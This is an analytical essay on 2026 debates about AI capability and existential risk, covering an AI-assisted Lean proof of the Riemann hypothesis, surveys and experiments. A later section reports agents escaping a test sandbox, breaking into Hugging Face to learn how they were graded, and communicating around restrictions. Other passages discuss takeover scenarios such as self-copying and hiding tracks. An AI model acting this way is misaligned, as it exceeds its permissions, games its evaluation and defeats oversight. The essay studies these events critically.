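Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of OpenAI's October results had already proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. Their real parts are then at most 7/8, so the error in the predicted count of primes up to n is at most about n^(7/8). For primes up to 10^100, ignoring factors that grow slowly, this guarantees roughly the first ten digits of the predicted count, compared with roughly the first 47 under the full hypothesis.

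#### What Alpöge and Claude each did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter in which Alpöge describes the work. Alpöge says he chose to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler "toy" setting, and steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

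The proof is based on an argument Sergei Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if one vanishes *m* times at every point being counted, there are at most *d*/*m* points. Finding repeated zeros involves differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of "theta lifts", a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain replaces one repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √X links. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

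He works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason to read his praise of the model with some care. But he was also giving away credit for the most famous theorem of the age, which few mathematicians would do lightly. His timeline starts with an argument that OpenAI had released on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so one company's AI result helped another company's model reach a larger result within six weeks.

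#### How others checked it

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. He published no readable version because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that experts had already vetted. Several checkers, written separately in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

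Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a further check at the University of Waterloo. One independent checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics who found some of the intermediate definitions empty. Empty definitions could make the proof harder to learn from, but they can't make the theorem false, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

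The usual worry about Lean, a proof checker, is that a bug could let a false proof through. Aaronson, a computer scientist, acknowledged that such bugs have existed and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit one. He was still willing to bet on the proof, noting that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, while several without one had. An error would now have to get past several independent programs in the same way.

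Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had predicted 2035, and in July they had predicted the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their forecasts often, but he thinks they really expected it much later than 2026. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

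### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the proof as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it closely for months and thought it promising. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything.

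About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of AI models. By 25 November the manuscript was still far from a proof. According to *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, Masullo had worked on it for 12 years and said it was not ready to submit. Chapter 13, which should derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. Number 10 reports that Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision".

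The mathematical physicist John Baez thinks Masullo's different route is worth understanding even if it fails. According to 羅, he also noticed that some of the AI agents people were using to repair the draft stopped halfway and used Alpöge and Claude's proof instead.

If Masullo succeeds, people will have shown that they could prove the hypothesis without a machine's help. This would not weaken the claim that a machine helped to do something original, because two people can each have an original idea when neither has seen the other's.

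### What people made of the proof

#### Marcus on expert guidance

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to direct it. Alpöge guided the work over months rather than getting the answer from a single prompt, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have managed without him.

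He is right that popular accounts left Alpöge out. But "expert guidance was essential" doesn't describe AI mathematics in general. The month before, most of OpenAI's results came from one prompt, and a Claude model found an algorithm for 3-SAT by itself. The need for guidance is also weak evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, since top human mathematicians rely on collaborators too, and nobody concludes that they fall short of human intelligence. Better evidence comes from ordinary work, such as freelance projects, most of which even the best agent still fails.

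Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts, and that at 250,000 pages it was hardly elegant. Alpöge's letter does describe new ideas, including the chain of theta lifts, though specialists will have to judge how new they are. Three days after Marcus's essay, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check.

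#### De Toffoli and Duede on understanding

In a piece about Navier–Stokes in *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) object to the word "proof". They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which lets people see why something is true and use the idea elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could have written an enormous logical proof without first grasping the main ideas, but AI has separated them. On this view, OpenAI produced an answer, much as the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* produced "42", but not a solution, which mathematicians must also be able to understand. They make the same case against the Riemann proof.

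They don't claim that understanding is enough without correctness. They recall that some mathematicians saw William Thurston's brilliant but incomplete proofs in geometry as a roadblock, because others could neither rely on the results nor get credit for completing the proofs.

Their account of what mathematicians want is persuasive, but calling the triumph "empty" is a stretch. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and the conclusions of all those theorems are now proven. The missing understanding may also come. Rubinstein is already writing a guide for human readers, with help from three companies' models. The guide, now 265 pages long, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright.

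#### Yates and Aaronson on a turning point

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and broadcaster Yates (2026) expects people to remember November 2026 as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Yates compares it to "Move 37" in a 2016 match of the board game Go, which experts took for a mistake until it helped the program AlphaGo win. If models can produce proofs in bulk, producing mathematics may no longer be the bottleneck in a mathematician's job.

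Aaronson mocks the phrase "stochastic parrots" in his title. He suspects that more such results will arrive while people are still trying to understand this one, and thinks they will probably take years to explain and rebuild the ideas for themselves. He considers P versus NP now the last of the great problems. The probability on prediction markets that somebody will settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

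"Overtaken" is more accurate for proving hard theorems than for mathematics as a whole. De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians also invent concepts, connect distant fields, teach, and decide which questions are worth asking. People posed all the problems described here, most of them long before language models existed.

#### Tao on digestion

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, has paid more attention to what happens after a proof appears. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three results from 20 November in order of how "digested" they were. A readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first. Alpöge and Buckmaster's new proof for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, which Williams (2026) describes as stronger than OpenAI's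 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, came second. Its strategy of building an approximate solution numerically and then correcting it to an exact one is clear, but the paper still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

Tao had explained why this matters on 3 September, when the Navier–Stokes problem was still open. The answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do. The problem was valuable mainly because work on it could lead to further advances, and Tao (2026) feared that a mostly AI-generated solution might "contaminate" it for that purpose. Presumably fewer people will spend years developing methods for a problem that a machine has already settled.

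The evidence so far is mixed. People simplified the 3-SAT refutation within days, and Claude produced shorter successors to the first Riemann proof within a week. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily one that anyone understands, and 76,000 lines of Lean is still a lot to read.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has yet to decide whether the Riemann proof earns its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

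### Which deflationist claims survive

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* (2025), Marcus quoted with approval the remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems", and added that they were suspect on anything unfamiliar. The quoted remark is now false, because language models have settled one conjecture that had resisted everyone for 80 years and another that had done so for 167. These results also refute, at least for mathematics, the view that a system trained to predict text can only return what people have put into it. Cropley's supposed ceiling, which put language models at the level of amateurs, is wrong too, since no amateur has come close to results like these.

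Franceschelli and Musolesi made a narrower claim that is harder to judge. They denied that AI agents can transform a field's way of thinking, as opposed to combining and exploring what is already there. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That sounds like combination on an enormous scale. Mathematicians will have to use the chain of theta lifts to find out whether it also changes how they think.

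Other deflationist claims never depended on whether machines can be original. A proof doesn't show that Claude means anything by its words, so it doesn't affect Bender's argument about meaning. It also doesn't show that a model will keep track of a chessboard or give correct medical advice. Marcus's claim that models are too unreliable to trust with many jobs is consistent with the results in mathematics, because a checker there discards the faulty attempts.

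### Beyond fields with a checker

Marcus's most important objection is that the success may not spread far. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which holds more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people wrote over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that led to little else. Buckmaster had called Navier–Stokes "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

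The comparison is unfair to Claude in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model. But Marcus is right about the checker. Suppose one in every thousand of a model's ideas is good. A perfect checker would pass only the good ones. A competent human reviewer who accepts 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones would pass about 51 of every thousand, and about 98% of those would be bad. Si and colleagues' reviewers were probably less reliable than this, since they barely agreed with one another about which proposals were better.

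So the method that works in mathematics should carry over to other fields roughly to the extent that their results can be checked easily and accurately. It should work well for finding faster algorithms, where a computer can test speed and correctness, and for much of programming. It should work less well for drug design, which still needs trials in patients, and least well for legal strategy or fiction, where there may be no agreed test. Even in mathematics, a check applies only to what was checked, as shown by the mismatch between OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs.

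Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, makes nearly the same distinction as Marcus but finds it much less reassuring. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He adds that earlier successes might have come from AI solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

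That answers the suspicion of cherry-picking fairly well. It doesn't show that AI research is as easy to test as mathematics, since a single experiment may take days on expensive chips and no program can yet verify that a research direction was worth pursuing. Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. Both expect AI to do best where results can be tested, but they disagree about how much of what matters can be tested.

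## Whether modest expectations justify little concern

Marcus has a low opinion of language models but is still alarmed by them. Many academics who share his opinion conclude instead that existential risk deserves little attention for now, because AI is nowhere near able to cause it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), for example, accepts that a superintelligent system, one far better than people at nearly everything, could be extremely dangerous if developers specified its goals badly. But it calls such systems remote, citing the AAAI survey and Apple's study of puzzles, and concludes that there is "plenty of time" to deal with them after more urgent harms.

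That conclusion depends on claims about AI's abilities that have held up poorly. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Fifteen months later, in the TasteVal study, a model chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts the researchers had recruited. Even a correct forecast that AGI is far off wouldn't be enough to justify little concern, because the safety work could take longer still. If AGI is 20 years away and learning to control it takes 25, work that starts now will finish five years too late.

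Other deflationists make arguments that could hold even if progress is faster. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is a 2023 essay by Richards, two other Montreal academics and Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives, but still think it very unlikely to wipe people out.

### How a machine might cause a catastrophe

Critics often complain that warnings of extinction don't explain how it would happen. Richards and colleagues look at how one species has driven another extinct: by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They find that AI does none of these. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they expect that a superintelligent system would want to preserve humanity. It could do without us only if machines ran every mine, power plant and chip factory, and building such an economy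 would take a long time and give people many "checkpoints" at which to stop.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the premises of this argument and find it weak. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.) They think checkpoints after superintelligence arrives would hardly help, because the system could earn money, manipulate people, break into computers and copy itself before anyone shut it down. An earlier checkpoint, when people decide whether to build it, is more promising. But developers would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to hold back, and no leading company paused in 2023.

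The first half of this reply is true almost by definition, since a superintelligent system would also be far better than people at persuasion and hacking. But it doesn't show that anyone will build such a system, or how quickly one could replace the world's power stations. The dependence argument also has a gap, because a machine that needs people to maintain its chips has a reason to keep some of them working but no reason to leave them in charge. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

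Some proposed routes to catastrophe don't require superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which researchers repurposed a drug-design program to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" path, on which smaller AI harms gradually weaken economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Richards and colleagues themselves accept that AI could kill millions, for instance if an automated nuclear strike system malfunctioned, and they think a flawed system is more likely to do this than a brilliant one.

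So the complaint that nobody has specified a mechanism is out of date. But the mechanisms are still mostly untested stories, and a detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable.

Another argument is that AI endangers people only through human failings such as carelessness and greed, so society can work on those and skip the study of AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this claim is either doubtful or uninformative. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If that also counts as a human failing, then so does every technological accident, and the advice to reduce human failings doesn't identify which ones to work on. Finding out which ones matter may require studying the extreme scenarios.

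### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Richards and colleagues object to making existential risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as a widely signed statement proposed in May 2023, though they don't want research on it to stop. They expect a focus on extinction to take attention away from surveillance, biased software and workers' livelihoods, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems. Salvaggio worries more about how the subject changes the conversation, since laws to stop AGI from controlling society sound apolitical and questions about how AI companies might control it don't. Salvaggio would like people at AGI conferences to discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, whose design outpaced its safety and whose failings changed how manufacturers build cars.

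Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that whether worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms is an empirical question. If total attention to AI's problems is fixed, more attention to extinction leaves less for bias. But alarm about extinction might also draw attention to the whole subject, including present harms. Häggström, whose sympathies are with AI safety, cites a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, which found that attention and resources for AI ethics had grown after that spring's open letters on extinction. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared shortly before, so the letters may not have caused the growth.

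Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that talk of extinction has the effects critics attribute to it, such as extra investment and laws aimed at the distant future. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. In 2024, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. A government distracted by talk of extinction would have done the reverse, though this is only one state in one year.

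#### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on public opinion. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so they would read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

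The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from immediate harms.

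One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the third study, which had 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. The equal impact ratings are odd, because existential harms could end the human species, and they suggest that people were recording how seriously they took a subject more than estimating its impact.

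The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract the public from bias and job losses. They are much weaker evidence about funding and policy, because participants can rate two problems as equally serious without having to divide a limited budget between them, as a research council must. Participants also saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see in years of news coverage, and the study didn't track budgets or legislators' time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

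### How sure a deflationist has to be

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) applies a rule from safety engineering to AI risk: the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticising a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that dismissing the risk takes far more certainty than monitoring it, so the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. The same reasoning applies to a deflationist who gives up the distraction argument but still thinks the risk is too small to bother with.

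Suppose a deflationist thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is 0.1%, and is 80% confident in the view of AI behind that figure. The other 20% goes to the view that AI will become much more capable, on which the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%.

This is about 21 times the deflationist's preferred figure, and nearly all of it comes from the view they think is probably wrong. If they were 95% confident in their own view, the total would still be 0.6%, and they would have to be 99% sure to bring it down to 0.2%. Someone who gives 80% to the alarming view and 20% to the deflationist one ends up at about 8%, not far below their original figure. Doubt about one's own view therefore changes the deflationist's estimate by a much larger factor than the pessimist's.

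Few people are justified in being 99% confident about the future of AI. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton's and LeCun's assessments differ so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This disagreement counts most strongly against LeCun's reported p(doom) of 0%, which allows no chance that he is the one who is mistaken.

#### Invented probabilities

The obvious objection is that these numbers are made up. If the deflationist gives the alarming view a 5% chance of being right instead of 20%, and that view puts the risk at 1% instead of 10%, the total falls to about 0.15%. The arithmetic doesn't show which inputs are right. The total also depends on how the two views' estimates are combined. A weighted average is correct if exactly one of the views is true. If they are two forecasters' guesses from the same evidence, it is also reasonable to average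 the logarithms of the odds, which lowers the original 2.08% to about 0.26%.

Price answers that risk managers always have to work with rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, and they had no large trials to rely on either. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers there thought it was about 1 in 100. The case shows that a rough estimate can be more useful than a precise but complacent one. But those engineers were assessing a rocket that already existed, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence. The argument is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it does little to justify quoting a figure of 2.08%.

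#### Wasted effort and rival dangers

A large risk doesn't by itself justify any particular response. If nobody knows how to reduce a 2% risk, more money may achieve nothing, whereas a cheap precaution that halves a 0.1% risk could be well worth paying for. Some responses also do damage. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting the open release of models, which might hinder a dangerous system but also make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. These are strong objections to specific policies, but a critic who used them to reject every policy would have to show that all available precautions are useless or harmful.

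Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk from AI to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs every earthly concern. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of AI causing it outweighs everything else, but so does any chance of the world ending in another way. They point out that society spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids, although an impact could wipe us out.

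The wager is a bad argument, but the calculation above contains no infinities, and Price notes that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. The asteroid comparison supports his case, because impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs seem to happen about once in a hundred million years, or roughly a one-in-a-million chance per century. The deflationist's own 0.1% is a thousand times higher. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are stronger alternatives for attention, and how AI compares with them depends mostly on how much good an extra year of work would do.

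### Danger without much ability

Marcus rejects the deflationist's assumption that less able AI is safer. On PBS on 31 August 2026, he called AI agents "fundamentally not actually that smart" and said they were dangerous partly for that reason (Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*). An agent told not to steal passwords can't be relied on to understand the instruction. Developers have added loops that make agents keep trying until something works, and companies run many agents at once, which multiplies the risk.

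Repetition matters because a break-in has to work only once, and an attacking program can detect whether it got in. As with formal proofs, a model can therefore fail on nearly every attempt and still be good at breaking into systems.

Unreliability offers some protection against a different danger, a long secret plan that a single mistake would expose. An agent that makes even occasional mistakes would rarely finish such a plan, just as a small error rate can spoil a long Tower of Hanoi solution. Low expectations of AI are therefore a fair reason to worry less about a hidden takeover, but not about careless deployment or people using AI to attack one another.

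### What the incidents of 2026 support

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find out how the test was graded. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used stolen credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible. In other incidents that came to light afterwards, OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions and had tried to upload malicious software to a public repository.

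Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years and that others often dismissed the predictions as hypothetical or alarmist. The researchers were right on this narrow point, since an AI system has now attacked an outside company without anyone telling it to.

The incident also counts somewhat against the argument about checkpoints. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, answered a question about AI causing extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He later became more worried. OpenAI took days to notice what its own agents were doing, though people did eventually notice and the harm was limited.

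It is harder to say what the break-in shows about AI itself. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, distinguishes three reactions. Enthusiasts thought it showed how capable OpenAI's models were. People worried about existential risk agreed, and thought that this capability was the problem. Many security specialists thought OpenAI had contained the models poorly, since it had deliberately lowered their safeguards for the test. Klonick takes the third view and accuses OpenAI of presenting its own negligence as evidence of its product's quality.

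There was a similar argument about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at its task. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint that writing about agents as if they had felt excitement or died for their comrades diverts attention from lax testing. They are right about the language, but a system without feelings can still break into another company for the sake of a test score, and that is also what safety researchers mean by a badly specified goal.

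Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects cruder dismissals, including the theory that the hack was a marketing stunt. Casey Newton, who wrote the piece and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answers that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. This seems the best reading of the July events. Negligence and capability both help explain them, because a weaker model would not have escaped the same poor containment.

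Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mostly side with the security specialists. They think known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that limiting what agents can do is more worthwhile than trying to perfect the agents' goals. But they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, gave too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. These concessions are substantial because their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute relied on society's resilience after deployment, and this harm occurred before deployment.

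They also claim support for their "continuity hypothesis". Bad behaviour by the agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at covering their tracks, so society was warned early. This is somewhat encouraging, but an agent that hid its tracks well wouldn't appear in anyone's list of incidents, so such a list can't show that all agents are bad at hiding. Many safety researchers expect agents to get better at it.

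The incident is also a test of Klonick's belief that fear of powerful machines leads to bad rules. The day after OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick thinks this addresses the wrong problem, and would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to others. But by Klonick's own account, the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, so in this case existential alarm led to a bill that includes part of what Klonick wants.

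### The extinction odds of September 2026

Most of the public first heard these probabilities in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic helped set off the alarm that month, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the estimate was "not unreasonable".

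Journalists listed Hubinger's figure alongside estimates of different things. Hinton's 10 to 20% is for AI causing extinction, with no ten-year deadline. Dario Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which many people might survive. The figures also aren't independent, since these researchers have read one another's work for years. Several similar estimates from one community are weaker evidence than the same number of estimates from people who had worked separately.

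Axios explains that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had given a one-in-ten chance of disaster before take-off. The public's interpretation seems fairer, because 10% is a safety warning if the researcher means it literally, and a researcher who has no idea of the odds would do better to say so.

Ball objects in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that reporters hardly asked where the numbers came from and assumed that people who build AI must know best. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He has a point, because people don't learn how governments or armies will respond to a model by training it. Some observers also suspected fear marketing, as Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But if builders have no special authority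 on doom, their reassurances carry no special weight either, and discarding their estimates doesn't show that the probability is low.

The uproar also complicates some earlier advice. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had concluded that messages about extinction did not produce sustained public mobilisation, while nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, did raise concern. In September, the risk of extinction did seize the public's attention, though it is unclear whether it can hold it.

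### Tufekci on the wrong nightmares

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had made a related charge against researchers themselves in "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in late 2025. She argued that they were so preoccupied with AGI, which may never arrive, that they overlooked harms such as chatbot addiction. According to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, someone in the audience objected that everybody already knew about those harms. Tufekci replied, "I don't really see these discussions," and said she instead kept seeing a choice between mass unemployment and human extinction.

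The journalist Alex Reisner made the same complaint about Yoshua Bengio, who warned at the conference that powerful AI might one day sway public opinion but didn't mention that fake videos already do. The omission matters because the future danger is largely a bigger version of the present one, and studying the fake videos might teach us something about both.

Tufekci's criticism is doubtful as a description of the field, though, and fits the best-known speakers better than the people in the audience. In the UCL survey, researchers named misinformation as their chief worry more than twice as often as existential risk. Reisner himself wrote that many developers were thinking about tangible problems while imagined ones dominated the public conversation.

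## Whether "complacency" explains the disagreement

Tufekci thinks AI researchers worry about the wrong things. Other critics accuse academics and journalists of refusing to look at what AI can already do, and offer explanations that range from wounded pride to the slowness of academic publishing. Good data support the point about publishing. The other explanations are mostly guesses about people's psychology, and deflationists make similar guesses about believers.

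### The accusers

Alexander Kustov of the University of Notre Dame addressed academics in a three-part series in 2026. He later revealed that an AI model had written the first part with no human editing. He wrote the second himself and the third with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI, Part III*, Kustov complains that his colleagues still imagine the typical AI user as a student cheating with GPT-3.5, and says the typical user is now a researcher directing agents through a long project. If he means that most users are researchers, that is doubtful, since there are far more students. He also calls it malpractice to do research without current AI tools. The series brought him death threats, but these don't show that he is right about academics.

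In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk mostly criticizes the press. He describes three kinds of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it is merely a "stochastic parrot", and that it won't have much effect on the economy. His main example is Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" in The New Yorker and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. Mounk compares her to a nineteenth-century priest who denounces the railways and is proud never to have ridden one.

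Rosenberg has written about the risks of superintelligence for more than a decade. In an essay for Big Think, he argues that society has entered denial, the first stage of grief, because people can't bear the thought of machines cleverer than they are.

The most careful version of this accusation comes from Kumar, Themelis and two colleagues, a mix of faculty and students in a research group at Boston University. They think intellectuals and artists are accepting weak arguments against AI because they feel a strong need to condemn it. Of these accusers, only they say at length that the believers have the same problem.

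### Status and livelihood

Kumar and colleagues start from the fact that AI threatens the incomes and standing of people who write, teach and make art for a living. They argue that these people therefore want reasons to reject AI, and that other writers, whose main reward is attention, compete to supply them. The view then spreads to people whose jobs are safe, because opposing AI has become a way to show moral seriousness and people who disagree risk mass criticism.

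The first step is fairly well supported. Professors have had to redesign their courses, and some freelance writers have lost work. Kumar and colleagues offer observation and argument for the later steps, but no measurements. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

A threat to academics' jobs explains why they would dislike AI, but not why they think it is weak. In Bloom's comparison, taxi drivers hated Uber because it worked. Similarly, the political scientist Kevin Munger fears in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that professors will become a "dockworkers union of knowledge", keeping out efficient technology to preserve their way of life. But a dockworker who campaigns against automated cranes doesn't usually doubt that they can lift containers. To explain academics' doubts about AI by the threat to their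 jobs, one has to add that dislike has distorted their judgement, and there is no evidence for that.

If the threat to jobs lowered people's estimates of AI, academics should expect less of it than people in the industry do. The surveys found little difference between AI researchers in academia and those in industry. But they left out the humanities professors Kumar and colleagues mainly have in mind, so the explanation could still be right about them. A survey could test it by comparing professors' estimates of AI with how easily AI could do their work.

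Munger also offers an explanation based on who becomes an academic. Academics give up a good deal of money for a job in which, once they have tenure, nobody can tell them what to do, so they will resist any AI that administrators or technology companies try to impose on them. This is plausible, but again it concerns who is in control. A professor might refuse an order to use AI while thinking it extremely capable.

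Rosenberg's theory of grief is the weakest of these explanations. Under this theory, a sceptic who argues back is in denial and one who gives in has reached the next stage, so it's hard to say what would count against it. His own evidence also suggests other explanations. In a survey from late 2019 and early 2020, computer scientists gave a 75% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to write simple algorithms in clean, readable code. Language models could do this many years before then. But hardly anyone in early 2020 felt that a machine was about to replace them, so the experts underestimated AI without any grief. Rosenberg also traces the latest wave of scepticism to the mixed reviews of GPT-5 in summer 2025, and disappointment with a product is a simpler explanation for that than grief.

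### Hostility to technology companies

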